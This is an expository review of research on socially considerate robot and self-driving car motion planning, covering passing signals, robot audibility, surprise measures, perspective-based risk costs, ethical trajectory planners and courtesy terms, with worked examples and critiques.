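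Goyal and colleagues tested what a robot's movement should make clear. In their first study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide to put stickers on easels, meeting a slow wheeled robot head-on as they went. Each person encountered five versions of the robot's software. One only avoided collisions, another made the robot's destination clear, and a third signalled a passing side picked at random by the researchers. The other two chose the side based on how the person was moving. One predicted which side the person would take, and the other, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging.

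| What the robot signalled | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Seconds of clear passage | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Its destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| A random side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| A side chosen by prediction | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| A side, by Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |

The fourth column shows how long before their closest point the two were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. The fifth shows the robot's share of the change that prevented a collision.

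Signalling the destination did not help. The robot did this by driving straight down the middle, which showed that it was heading for the far end but not which side the person should take. When the robot signalled a side instead, the two settled on sides about a second earlier, even though the robot's choice was sometimes random and often went against custom. People thought the robot more competent only when it adapted to them.

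These results don't show that people understood the signals. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The time in the fourth column also increases whenever the robot and the person are going to miss each other, no matter which of them moved, so some of the gain may come from the robot making room. The researchers added the last two measures after the study, as an exploratory analysis.

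In a second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They rated the versions much the same, but still had a clear passage earlier with Social Momentum (2.35 seconds ahead) than with the version that signalled nothing (0.81 seconds). The robot's movement seems to have helped even when people were too busy to notice the difference. However, they could see the robot coming, so the result may not apply to someone who is facing the sink and can't see it.

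How close a robot comes to a person also depends on how far its arms reach. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid about the height of a child walked up to seated people from the front, holding its arms in one of four positions. The further its arms reached forward, the closer its front came to the person, even with its base in the same place. A planner that measures distance only from the base would overestimate the distance between the kitchen robot's knife and a person.

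### Coming from behind

Researchers disagree about the best direction for a robot to approach a person from, but most findings favour the front, where the person can see it, according to *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a 2024 review of social robot navigation. In an earlier study by Neggers and colleagues, people standing still were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than when it passed in front or at the side. Their 2022 paper also found that walkers were less comfortable when a robot overtook them than when it came towards them. The review describes another study in which people followed by a robot often looked back, partly to see whether it was about to bump into them, and the researchers concluded that the robot might do better to travel in front.

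A person facing away may hear the robot, depending on the robot and the room. Agrawal, Wessels and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Matters*, played recordings of two robots to 18 people over headphones, mixed with the noise of machines and crowds. They adjusted the volume to find the distance at which listeners could pick out the robot about 79 per cent of the time. A four-legged robot was audible at 17.80 metres on average, but a wheeled one had to come within 3.45 metres. At one metre per second, the wheeled robot would give a person less than four seconds' notice.

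Averaged over both robots, the distance fell from 18.60 metres when background noise was at the level of normal conversation to 2.75 metres when it was at the level of a noisy restaurant. Giving people the task of watching a stream of letters made almost no difference, although people may be more absorbed in their work than in that task. The distances are estimated from how sound fades in open space, so they would be different in a kitchen with hard walls.

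A person who hears the robot must also work out where it is. In *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds*, Wessels, de Heuvel and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people in virtual reality to point at robots they could hear but not see. When a robot came straight towards them and stopped seven metres away, their aim was off by about 10.5 degrees on average, or 1.3 metres at that distance. Adding an alert sound like those on electric cars made no significant difference. But an earlier experiment by Cha and colleagues (2018) found that added sound helped people locate a robot behind a curtain.

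The different results may be due to loudness. Wessels and colleagues played the robots' own sounds at the same level, so even the quietest robot was easy to hear without an alert. Their robots also never stopped behind the listener, so the study cannot show how well people locate a robot behind them.

In the virtual reality study, the robot with a soft hum was the least annoying but also the hardest to locate. Agrawal and colleagues, however, found that the easier robot to detect was also the less annoying one. Listeners heard the four-legged robot from much further away than the wheeled one, but rated it only 2.61 out of 7 for annoyance, compared with 4.39 for the wheeled robot. The four-legged robot's rhythmic footsteps stood out from the background noise without being unpleasant. A robot that works behind people might therefore do better with an audible step than with an alarm.

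In *SRL Proxemics* (2026), five of 18 people who tried wearable robot arms similarly suggested quiet sounds that would let them keep track of an arm without looking, such as a soft hum while it works behind their back. The researchers did not test this idea, and none of these experiments tested the kitchen robot's solution of saying a few words to a person who is facing away.

### Surprise in traffic

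Drivers rely on expectations too. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues measured surprise on the road using a program trained on real traffic to predict each vehicle's position over the next few seconds. Each prediction is a probability distribution over possible positions. The researchers compared a vehicle's actual position with a prediction made, for example, one second earlier.

The basic formula for surprise works badly here because position is continuous. It requires dividing the road into small sections, and halving the length of a section roughly halves its probability, which adds about one bit of surprise even though nothing on the road has changed. Residual Information avoids this problem because it divides one probability by another, so the section length cancels out.

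Another approach measures how much new information changes the forecast. When a car brakes hard, the forecast of where it will be changes before its position looks unusual, so this method can detect the braking sooner. The standard version, Bayesian surprise, also reacts to information that wouldn't surprise anyone. If a car on a motorway has its indicator on, it may change lanes or the driver may have forgotten to switch the indicator off. Learning which is true changes the forecast, though neither would be surprising. The researchers' own version, Antithesis, counts only outcomes that seemed unlikely before and have since become more likely.

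They tried these measures on two events that Waymo cars recorded. In the first, a car suddenly cut in front of another, and in the second, a car stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as intended. But they chose both events for being surprising, so the test can't show how often the measures would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. They also didn't ask any drivers how surprised they were.

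The researchers suggest that a self-driving car could use such measures to evaluate its own driving. The car would have to predict its movements as other people would, from less information than its sensors provide. A driver who has the car in his blind spot, or a pedestrian looking at her phone, may not know it is there. If the car used its full forecast to judge how surprised they would be, it would make the same mistake as the robot that judged surprise by its own script.

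It would also have to decide which surprises matter. An unexpected stop on a parallel road may surprise a driver without affecting him, while a cyclist who deliberately cuts close behind a moving car isn't surprised by how near it is. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest that a traffic conflict should require both closeness and surprise. This is a sensible way to find near misses but would be a poor test of propriety, because a driver whose neighbour tailgates him every morning will soon stop being surprised, even though the tailgating is still improper.

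A car can reduce surprise by using external human-machine interfaces, such as lights, displays and sounds, to signal to people outside. Wessels and colleagues cite earlier research in which alert sounds made quiet electric cars much easier to detect. A pedestrian who hears such a sound knows that a car is there, but not whether it will stop. A light or a written message can convey that, but only to someone who sees and understands it.

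Street noise may drown out a car's warning sound, and some pedestrians cannot hear it. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) examines both problems in a study of audio-visual signals with hearing, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. Braking early and gently is often simpler, because pedestrians already know what a slowing car means.

### Should a robot always warn?

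The knife case suggests a rule that a robot should always warn people before approaching them. The rule is easy to program and doesn't require the robot to work out what anyone knows.

Warnings from robots can annoy people. Residents have complained about robotaxis that honk. The review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* discusses a proposal that robots should use their voice or flashing lights at blind corners. It argues against this because even people avoid shouting in corridors, and the signals might annoy workers in shops. It suggests a wider turn instead, which lets the robot and the people round the corner see each other sooner.

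Frequent warnings also become less informative. If a robot calls out on every trip through the kitchen but passes behind the cook on only one trip in ten, nine out of ten calls don't concern her, and she will probably stop turning round.

A robot could instead warn only those who would otherwise be surprised. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (2012) describes a traffic service that did something similar. It kept a simple model of what a typical user would expect at each time of day, compared this with current traffic and marked the differences as surprising in its alerts. Regular commuters expect a jam at rush hour, so they don't need an alert about it. The kitchen robot would likewise stay quiet if the woman had just watched it pick up the knife and turn towards her.

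This approach fails if the robot misjudges what she knows. The robot should warn her when it is unsure, because an unnecessary warning is usually less harmful than startling her near a knife.

Warnings can also give false reassurance. Suppose a cook whose robot gives no warnings thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is behind her at any moment. After months with a robot that always calls out, she may take silence to mean that the chance is only 0.1 per cent. If the loudspeaker then fails, finding the robot behind her carries about 10 bits of surprise instead of 4.3, and she is more likely to have stepped back without looking. On the road, a light showing that one car is stopping may lead a pedestrian to cross in front of a second car that has not detected her.

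A warning can also become a way to claim right of way. A cyclist may hear a horn as a demand to move, and "behind you" can mean either "stay where you are and I'll go round" or "get out of my way". If a robot says "behind you" and keeps going at the same speed, it leaves the person in front to do all the avoiding.

Goyal and colleagues' measure of the robot's share of avoidance could detect this. If the share drops once a robot starts giving warnings, the warnings are making people move. Even the most accommodating version of their robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding, although its low speed limited how much it could do.

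A robot should therefore warn people when its approach would surprise them in a way that matters, and its plan should still be acceptable if they don't react to the warning. In the kitchen, it could speak from across the room, wait for the woman to turn or answer, and stop well out of reach if she doesn't, since she may be wearing headphones.

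## Risk as other road users see it

A self-driving car overtakes a slower car on a motorway and moves back in front of it. Its sensors have tracked the slower car throughout, and it estimates that a crash is very unlikely. But the other driver couldn't see it in her blind spot, and first notices it a few metres ahead of her. She may brake hard or swerve. Even if she does neither, she will probably feel that someone has put her in danger.

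*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a motion planner should also estimate the risk from the other driver's perspective. Planning research often looks at the reverse case, in which another vehicle cuts in and the self-driving car has to respond. One example is the motorway scenario in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how self-driving cars prepare for events that may or may not happen.

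### Seeing, expecting and getting hurt

The overtaken driver's view of the risk can differ from the car's for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Another driver may not see the self-driving car, depending on her mirrors, the car's position and how long it has been in view. A cyclist riding behind both cars might see the whole manoeuvre. The self-driving car can reduce the risk by staying where the driver can see it for a few seconds before moving in.

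She may also see the car but expect it to do something other than what it does. If it has driven beside her for a minute, she has reason to think it will stay in its lane. An indicator can correct her expectation, but only if she can see it.

Finally, a crash may hurt her more than it hurts the people in the self-driving car. When the front of one car hits the door of another, the person behind the door is usually hurt more, and a cyclist would be hurt worse still. She could watch the entire manoeuvre, predict it correctly and still be injured, so only more room or less speed reduces this risk.

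### Two estimates of the same collision

Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision. The planner multiplies the severity of each possible collision by its probability and adds up the results. If the only possible collision has a severity of 50 and a probability of 0.02, the risk is 1.

The planner makes this calculation twice for each other road user, o. In the formulas, e stands for the ego vehicle, meaning the self-driving car doing the planning.

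- R(e←o) is the risk of a collision with o from the car's perspective. It uses the car's uncertainty about where o will be.
- R(o←e) is the risk of the same collision from o's perspective. It uses the car's estimate of how uncertain o is about where the car will be.

The planner then combines these risks over all N other road users and over every moment n of the plan:

- egoistic cost: Jₑ = (w/N) Σₙ Σₒ γₙ R(e←o)
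- altruistic cost: Jₐ = (w/N) Σₙ Σₒ γₙ R(o←e)
- collective cost: J꜀ = (Jₑ + Jₐ)/2

Here, w is the weight of risk compared with the planner's other aims, and γₙ is the weight of moment n. The planner takes one of these costs and adds penalties for leaving the intended route or speed, for crossing lane markings and for abrupt control. It picks the sequence of controls with the lowest total, carries out the first step and plans again.

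An invented example shows how the costs can favour different manoeuvres. The car is overtaking on a country road while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The car can move back in early, leaving little room for the overtaken driver, or late, getting close to the lorry, or at a point in between. For simplicity, the example covers one moment, w and γ both equal 1, and the other penalties are the same for all three manoeuvres.

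| Manoeuvre | Car's risk from overtaken car | Car's risk from lorry | Overtaken driver's risk | Lorry driver's risk | Jₑ | Jₐ | J꜀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in early | 2 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 1.5 | 7 | 4.25 |
| Move in between | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Move in late | 0 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 4.75 |

The egoistic planner moves in early because a crash with the lorry would be much worse for its passengers. The altruistic planner moves in late. This is best for the overtaken driver, and the lorry driver is fairly safe either way. The collective planner chooses the manoeuvre in between.

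The collective cost counts each road user's risk once, including the car's own, but does not depend on who bears it. Suppose a fourth manoeuvre gave the overtaken driver a risk of 10 and everybody else none. Its collective cost would be 2.5, so the planner would choose it over the compromise, although her risk would rise from 6 to 10. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, similarly worries that a system might reduce the total number of crashes by moving danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists.

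Dividing by N also makes the risk costs depend on how many vehicles are in the scene. If eight more vehicles arrive, none of them at any risk, N rises from 2 to 10 and all the risk costs fall to a fifth of what they were. The ranking in the table stays the same, but risk now counts for much less against keeping to the intended speed. The extra vehicles don't make the overtaken driver any safer, so a planner should probably leave vehicles that its choice cannot affect out of N.

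### What the simulations found

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three costs in 683 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing motion planners. Researchers had designed 547 T-junction scenarios and 71 merging scenarios by hand. The other 65 came from recordings of traffic on an American motorway.

The team ran each scenario seven times. The altruistic and collective planners ran three times each, with other road users' uncertainty about the car set to low, moderate and high. The egoistic planner ran once, because that uncertainty does not affect it.

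At one junction, the car needed to turn left across traffic. With the egoistic cost, it turned before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, but with either of the other two costs it stopped and let the vehicle pass.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. These percentages alone do not show that the exchange was worthwhile, because their baselines differ. But the collective planner's overall collective cost was equal to or lower than the egoistic planner's at every level of uncertainty, and the difference was greatest when uncertainty was low.

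The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. At the junctions it covered less distance than the egoistic planner (46 to 51 metres on average, compared with 52) and came slightly closer to the nearest vehicle (3.6 to 4.0 metres between centres, compared with 4.1). The simulation may explain part of this, because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not steer around a car waiting in a junction, which put it in more danger.

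The collective planner had the lowest collective cost, which is not very surprising because it was designed to minimize that cost. This result was not guaranteed, since the planner also had to follow its route, and the size of the trade-off is useful to know. But the study measured risk with the planner's own formula and did not report how many vehicles collided.

The junctions make up 80 per cent of the scenarios, so they also dominate the averages. The team's printed formula for weighted averages would increase their weight further. It multiplies the sum of the costs in each group by the size of the group, which would give the junctions about 97 per cent of the weight if all scenarios had similar costs.

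### Why the car merges boldly when others can predict it

In one merging scenario, the car had to join a line of vehicles. When the other drivers' uncertainty about the car was low, the collective planner made it accelerate into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, the planner made the car slow down and take a larger gap behind the second vehicle.

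Uncertainty about a car's position spreads risk over more of the road. Suppose the car would hit the vehicle behind only if it ended up between 3 and 8 metres further back than planned. If the driver of that vehicle can predict the car's position with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the probability of a collision from her perspective is about 0.1 per cent. If she can predict it only with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the probability for the same movement is about 22 per cent, so the planner has to look for more room.

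A planner that uses this cost therefore has a reason to be easy to predict. Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that considering other people can even help the car to travel efficiently. Their results for the collective planner give this some support:

| Scenarios | Planner | Others' uncertainty | Distance travelled (m) | Deviation from route and speed | Distance to nearest vehicle (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
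| Merging | Egoistic | (no effect) | 92.55 | 416.65 | 9.31 |
| | Collective | Low | 94.16 | 406.80 | 9.12 |
| | Collective | High | 91.60 | 427.57 | 9.52 |
| T-junctions | Egoistic | (no effect) | 52.33 | 1,044.13 | 4.10 |
| | Collective | Low | 51.71 | 1,050.49 | 4.24 |
| | Collective | High | 52.03 | 1,054.25 | 4.10 |
| Motorway | Egoistic | (no effect) | 108.95 | 650.06 | 5.60 |
| | Collective | Low | 108.23 | 646.54 | 5.57 |
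| | Collective | High | 109.52 | 653.67 | 5.67 |

When merging, the car went 2.6 metres further if other road users had low uncertainty than if they had high uncertainty, and left 40 centimetres less space to the nearest vehicle. At junctions and on the motorway, it went slightly further when their uncertainty was high. In all three groups, it kept closer to its intended route and speed when their uncertainty was low, by 4.9 per cent for merging, 1.1 per cent on the motorway and 0.4 per cent at junctions. The car was therefore bolder with low uncertainty mostly when merging, which accounts for about a tenth of the scenarios. At junctions, the egoistic planner kept closest to its intended route and speed.

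The formula also gives odd results when uncertainty is very high. In the example with the gap, a standard deviation of 50 metres gives a collision probability of only about 4 per cent, because the driver's estimate is spread over so much road that little of it falls on the dangerous part. According to the formula, a driver with almost no idea where the car is would be safer than one with a rough idea. Tolksdorf and colleagues cap the uncertainty for numerical reasons, which should reduce the problem. A planner for real roads would need a rule that treats complete ignorance as a reason for caution.

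### Is this self-reflection?

Tolksdorf and colleagues call the planner's behaviour "a form of self-reflection" and a prerequisite for socially acceptable driving. The behaviour would count as self-reflection only if the car worked out how predictable it is to a particular driver, given where she is sitting, what she has had time to see and whether the car has signalled.

In the simulations, the researchers supplied most of that judgement. A prediction program gave a baseline uncertainty about the car's movement, and they multiplied it by a factor below, equal to or above 1. They used the same factor for every other vehicle in a scenario, because some scenarios contained more than 20 vehicles and separate factors would have required too many simulations. The simulations therefore treated a driver with the car in her blind spot like one with a clear view of it, so the study did not test the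 case it begins with.

The researchers say that models of what other road users can predict are at an early stage. Some of the information these models need should be obtainable. For example, a car could estimate another vehicle's blind spots from that vehicle's shape and position, and track how long the car itself has been in them.

A harder problem is that the planner assumes other people expect, on average, what the car plans to do, and differ only in how sure they are. But the overtaken driver may be confident that nobody is beside her, or that the car beside her will stay in its lane. The formula cannot represent someone who is confident and wrong. If the planner treated her confidence as low uncertainty, it would cut in boldly.

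Using her actual beliefs would not solve this. If she thinks nobody is there, she sees almost no risk, so a car that minimized risk as she sees it would do best to stay hidden. The planner should consider both how risky the plan would look to her once she noticed the car and the danger her mistake creates until then. She might change lanes into a car she doesn't know about. To estimate this danger, the planner has to predict what she will do based on a false belief.

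The simulated vehicles followed fixed paths, so their drivers could not act on their beliefs by braking when startled or making room to be friendly. The overall effect on the results is hard to judge, because real drivers can often prevent a crash by reacting but can also cause one further back by braking suddenly.

The study also provides little evidence about injuries. Severity depended on collision energy, and fully swapping the two vehicles' speeds made severity behave so differently that the researchers could not compare the perspectives fairly. They therefore swapped only part of the speed information, and they expect that a full swap would make the risks more unequal. Their illustration includes a cyclist, but they report no separate results for cyclists or pedestrians, who are the most vulnerable in a crash.

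No one asked people what they felt, either. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar measures of risk correlated with perceived risk. That is a reason to try the method, but it calculates the risk another driver would find if she used the car's formula, which may not match her fear. Researchers could test this directly by putting people in a driving simulator, having the car overtake them using each of the three costs, and recording how risky they rated each pass and how hard they braked.

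Such a test should cover acceptability as well as fear, since conduct that people expect can still be improper. If a car always pushed in front of others, other drivers would soon find it predictable, and this planner would then let it push in more boldly.

### An earlier planner that shares out risk

The best-known earlier attempt to build ethics into a motion planner comes from Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which appeared in a journal in 2023. Their planner generates many possible paths and gives each road user a risk for each path, calculated as the probability of a collision times the harm to that person. It then chooses the path with the lowest cost for risk, comfort and progress together. The risk part is

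J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight, and each of the other terms expresses an ethical principle:

- J_B is the average risk, so a path scores better if it lowers the total.
- J_E is the average difference between any two risks, so a path scores worse if it loads the risk onto one person.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- J_R reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, such as a driver who breaks a traffic rule.

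The equality term would change the outcome on the country road. The compromise there involves four risks (1, 4, 6 and 1), with an average of 3 and an average difference between them of 3. The manoeuvre that puts all the risk on the overtaken driver has risks of 0, 0, 10 and 0, with a lower average (2.5) but a greater average difference (5). If these two terms have equal weights and we ignore the rest, the compromise is better because its total is lower (6 against 7.5), whereas the collective cost favours the other manoeuvre.

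Tolksdorf and colleagues say that this planner takes no account of differences between road users in either uncertainty or severity. They are right about uncertainty, because it uses only the car's own predictions. A driver with the car in her blind spot gets the same collision probability as one who is watching it. But the criticism is wrong about severity. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm separately for each party, starting with the sudden change in speed that a crash causes:

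Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary cyclist, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, at 50 kilometres per hour, the cyclist's speed changes by about 47 kilometres per hour and the car's by about 3. The model then uses American crash data to estimate harm from these speed changes, with different settings for people inside and outside vehicles. In this respect, the older planner accounts for more of the difference between a car and a cyclist than the 2026 simulations did.

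In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) notes that if another vehicle brakes for something beyond the range of the car's sensors, the planner may assign that vehicle responsibility for the resulting danger, even though it reacted properly. Missing information also limits perspective-taking, because a car cannot fully work out what another driver sees if some of it is hidden from the car.

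The thesis also explains why the planner uses neither an egoistic nor an altruistic principle. Both depend on knowing which road user is the self-driving car, and Geisslinger agrees with the philosopher John Rawls that fair principles shouldn't depend on one's own position. The collective cost would meet this requirement because it weights the car's risk and other people's risks equally.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, which weighted its principles equally, to a selfish planner and a standard one that ignored risk in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Most risks were close to zero, so they examined the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly lower risks than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks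 because a crash hurts them more.

The simulated crashes were less encouraging, because the ethical and selfish planners did a similar amount of harm to at least some of the people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because their simulated road users did not react to the car. They developed the planner at the Technical University of Munich, which said that road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow (TUM, 2023).

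### The dispute over the principles

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a short criticism of the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, its objections are that some of the principles have been taken out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The principles conflict, as the average and the equality term did on the country road, but this need not be a defect. Geisslinger argues in his thesis that any single principle gives a counterintuitive answer in some scenario. A weighted sum is one way to settle conflicts between several principles, but the outcome in hard cases then depends on the weights. To set them, he asked volunteers nine questions in an open, unrepresentative survey. He averaged their answers, although they disagreed widely on some questions, and he admits that the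 result is a compromise rather than a consensus.

The complaint about context is easiest to understand for J_M. Geisslinger and colleagues cite Rawls for this term, but he was asking how the basic institutions of a society should treat its worst-off members. The planner applies his idea to the worst injury that could result from the next few seconds of driving, however unlikely that injury is. A crash with a probability of one in a billion then counts as much as the same crash with a probability of one in ten. The other terms do take probability into account, so how much this affects the planner's choices depends on the weight of J_M.

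The responsibility term looks more troubling. J_B divides the sum of the risks by their number, but J_R, as Geisslinger and colleagues print it, does not. Suppose there are four risks and the planner holds a pedestrian half responsible for hers. Her risk then has a weight of 1/4 in J_B and 1/2 in J_R. Because J_R is subtracted, the net weight is −1/4, so these two terms together would reward the car for endangering her. Geisslinger and colleagues write that the planner should never do this, and the division may be missing only from the printed formula. The simulations could not have revealed the error because they did not include responsibility.

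Geisslinger and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Kirchmair and Paulo. In the thesis submitted in October 2023, Geisslinger defends the choice of principles in general terms and concedes that a selection from the literature may be incomplete.

The older planner's limit on risk could be especially useful for a propriety check. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk and allow a path above it only if there is no permissible alternative. In their example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind, however much time it would save by passing. If the planner only weighed risk against time, a large enough saving could justify passing. They calculate the risk from the car's own predictions and leave the limit for society to decide.

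A car could apply a similar limit to the risk as the cyclist would see it, though neither team has tried this. The limit would have to be applied carefully in a city, where dozens of people may be walking along the pavement with their backs to the traffic. If the planner assumed that any of them might step out and that none of them knew the car was coming, it might find no acceptable path, and the car would never move.

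## Courtesy and what other road users want

A self-driving car can keep everybody's risk low and still be inconsiderate. It can stop across a side road and block a driver who wants to turn out of it, stay level with someone who needs to change lanes for the next exit, or slip into every gap that drivers leave for one another. People would object to a human who drove like this, and they may also object to too much caution. According to *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, drivers can cause annoyance or misunderstanding by being either too conservative or too aggressive.

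Courtesy means taking into account how much one's plans inconvenience others. A motion planner can include this inconvenience among the things it tries to minimize, alongside delay, discomfort and danger. The car then takes a slightly slower path if that spares someone else enough trouble.

An altruistic car would do more than a courteous one and try to solve problems it had no part in causing. Caution is a response to danger or doubt, and it can be discourteous. *How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) describes a Waymo car that got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never came to a full stop. Anyone behind it had to wait too. Courtesy also differs from obeying the law, because a car with legal priority over a driver in a side road can still let her out.

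### Counting the inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that better planning was making cars ruder. Many planners predict what people will do and keep out of their way. More recent ones also predict how people will react to the car, so they can work out that a driver will brake if the car cuts in. If the planner counts only the car's own costs, it will cut in. Sun and colleagues therefore add a courtesy term:

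C = C_self + λ × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self is the car's own cost, and λ sets how much courtesy matters. C_H is the cost to the human driver if the car carries out its plan and she responds as best she can. C_alt is her cost under an alternative. So the car incurs a penalty for making her worse off than under the alternative, but gets no reward for making her better off. Sun and colleagues justify this by citing the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

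They tried three alternatives:

1. The car is not there at all.
2. The car is there only to help her, for instance by braking so that she can change lanes.
3. The car keeps doing what it was doing, for instance holding its speed.

The choice of alternative can determine who goes first. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right while the car approaches from her left. Under the first two alternatives, she would have turned without waiting, so the car is penalized for making her wait and slows down. Under the third, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car goes first without a penalty.

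The third alternative is the fairest to the car's passengers, but if the car was already rushing towards a gap, continuing to do so counts as no inconvenience to others, however rude it is.

In other simulations, a higher λ made the car leave more room when it merged in front of a human driver. When the human was driving faster, the car merged behind instead. To test whether people drive courteously, the team took 153 recorded lane changes from a Californian motorway. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes, one with the courtesy term and one without, then used both to predict the other 53. The function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to those the drivers took.

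This is decent evidence that the term describes something real, because the team tested it on lane changes it had not used for fitting. But the term may reflect self-protection rather than courtesy, since a driver who leaves plenty of room when pulling in front of someone also lowers his own risk of being hit from behind. Both cost functions penalized being near other cars, though perhaps not in a way that accounts for this motive.

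### Weighing two people's rewards

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how someone divides rewards between himself and another person, and they write it as an angle φ:

g = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

An egoist, at an angle of 0°, counts only his own reward. A prosocial person, at 45°, counts both rewards equally, and an altruist, at 90°, counts only the other person's. A competitive person, at −45°, gains from the other's loss. In the studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40 per cent are individualistic.

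They mainly used the angle to predict how other drivers would move. Their program tracks a car, calculates how it would move for various angles, and picks the angle that best fits its actual movement. In 92 recorded merges on another Californian motorway, this reduced the error in predicted positions by 25 per cent compared with a program in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles. About 5 points of this came from modelling the drivers as egoists who react to one another. Estimating the angle cut the error by about 20 per cent compared with that egoistic model.

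Merging drivers tended to be more competitive than those already in the lane. One driver first refused to make room for another car, then dropped back, and closed the gap again once the car was in. His estimated angle rose and fell accordingly, so the angle seems to describe a driver's current behavior more than his character.

How people treat each other in the recordings does not settle how a car should treat them. Schwarting and colleagues tested the car's driving only in simulation, where it turned left after an oncoming driver slowed for it. They suggest that a car might act more competitively when merging, as people do. Sun and colleagues are warier of imitation because a cost function learned from human drivers may not be the one we want a car to follow.

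*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) later adjusted the formula, replacing the other person's reward with a courtesy cost and keeping the angle between 0° and 45° so that the car never puts the other driver's interests above its own. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) holds that the best angle for traffic lies somewhere between pure egoism and pure altruism.

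### Doing what the other driver wants

Ren and colleagues' planner compares the car's movement with the movement that the other driver would like it to make:

cost = own expected cost + β × (wanted motion − planned motion)²

The weight β sets how much the car accommodates the other driver. To find the motion she wants, the planner first looks for pairs of movements, one for the car and one for her, in which neither could do better by changing only their own movement. It then picks the pair that suits her best. Because the planner cannot be certain what she intends, it averages over her possible intentions.

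The planner also has to consider what the other driver thinks the car intends. In one simulation, a car that assumed the other driver already knew its intentions mistook an aggressive driver for a mild one and backed off only at step 37. A car that allowed for the driver misunderstanding its intentions stopped before it reached the crossing.

Ren and colleagues tested the penalty at a simulated intersection, with no human participants. The table shows the results as they raised β with a non-aggressive driver on the other road.

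| β | Departure from what she wanted (thousandths) | Steps until the two agreed | Who went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39.4 | 43 | Car |
| 0.10 | 31.2 | 44 | Car |
| 0.15 | 14.8 | 45 | Human |
| 0.30 | 11.2 | 49 | Human |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 57 | Human |
| 0.70 | 2.2 | 20 | Human |

With the penalty at 0.50, the car gave way so hesitantly that the car and the other driver needed 57 steps to agree, compared with 20 when it gave way plainly. With no penalty, they agreed after one step because the car forced her to yield. At 0.10 the car still went first, which Ren and colleagues describe as gently forcing her to yield. They count this as sophisticated behaviour, though the other driver might find it pushy.

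### One merge, three answers

Suppose a self-driving car is joining a motorway from a slip road that runs into a human driver's lane. It can speed up and merge well ahead of her, keep its speed and merge just ahead, or slow down and merge behind. She would like it to slow to 22 metres per second and merge behind her. The costs below are invented. λ is 1, the angle is 45° and β is 0.5. Sun and colleagues' formula appears twice, with different alternatives each time.

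| Manoeuvre | Speed (m/s) | Car's cost | Her cost | Sun: car absent | Sun: car keeps its speed | Schwarting: reward | Ren: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge well ahead | 30 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | −4.2 | 37 |
| Merge just ahead | 26 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | −4.9 | 9 |
| Merge behind | 22 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | −5.7 | 8 |

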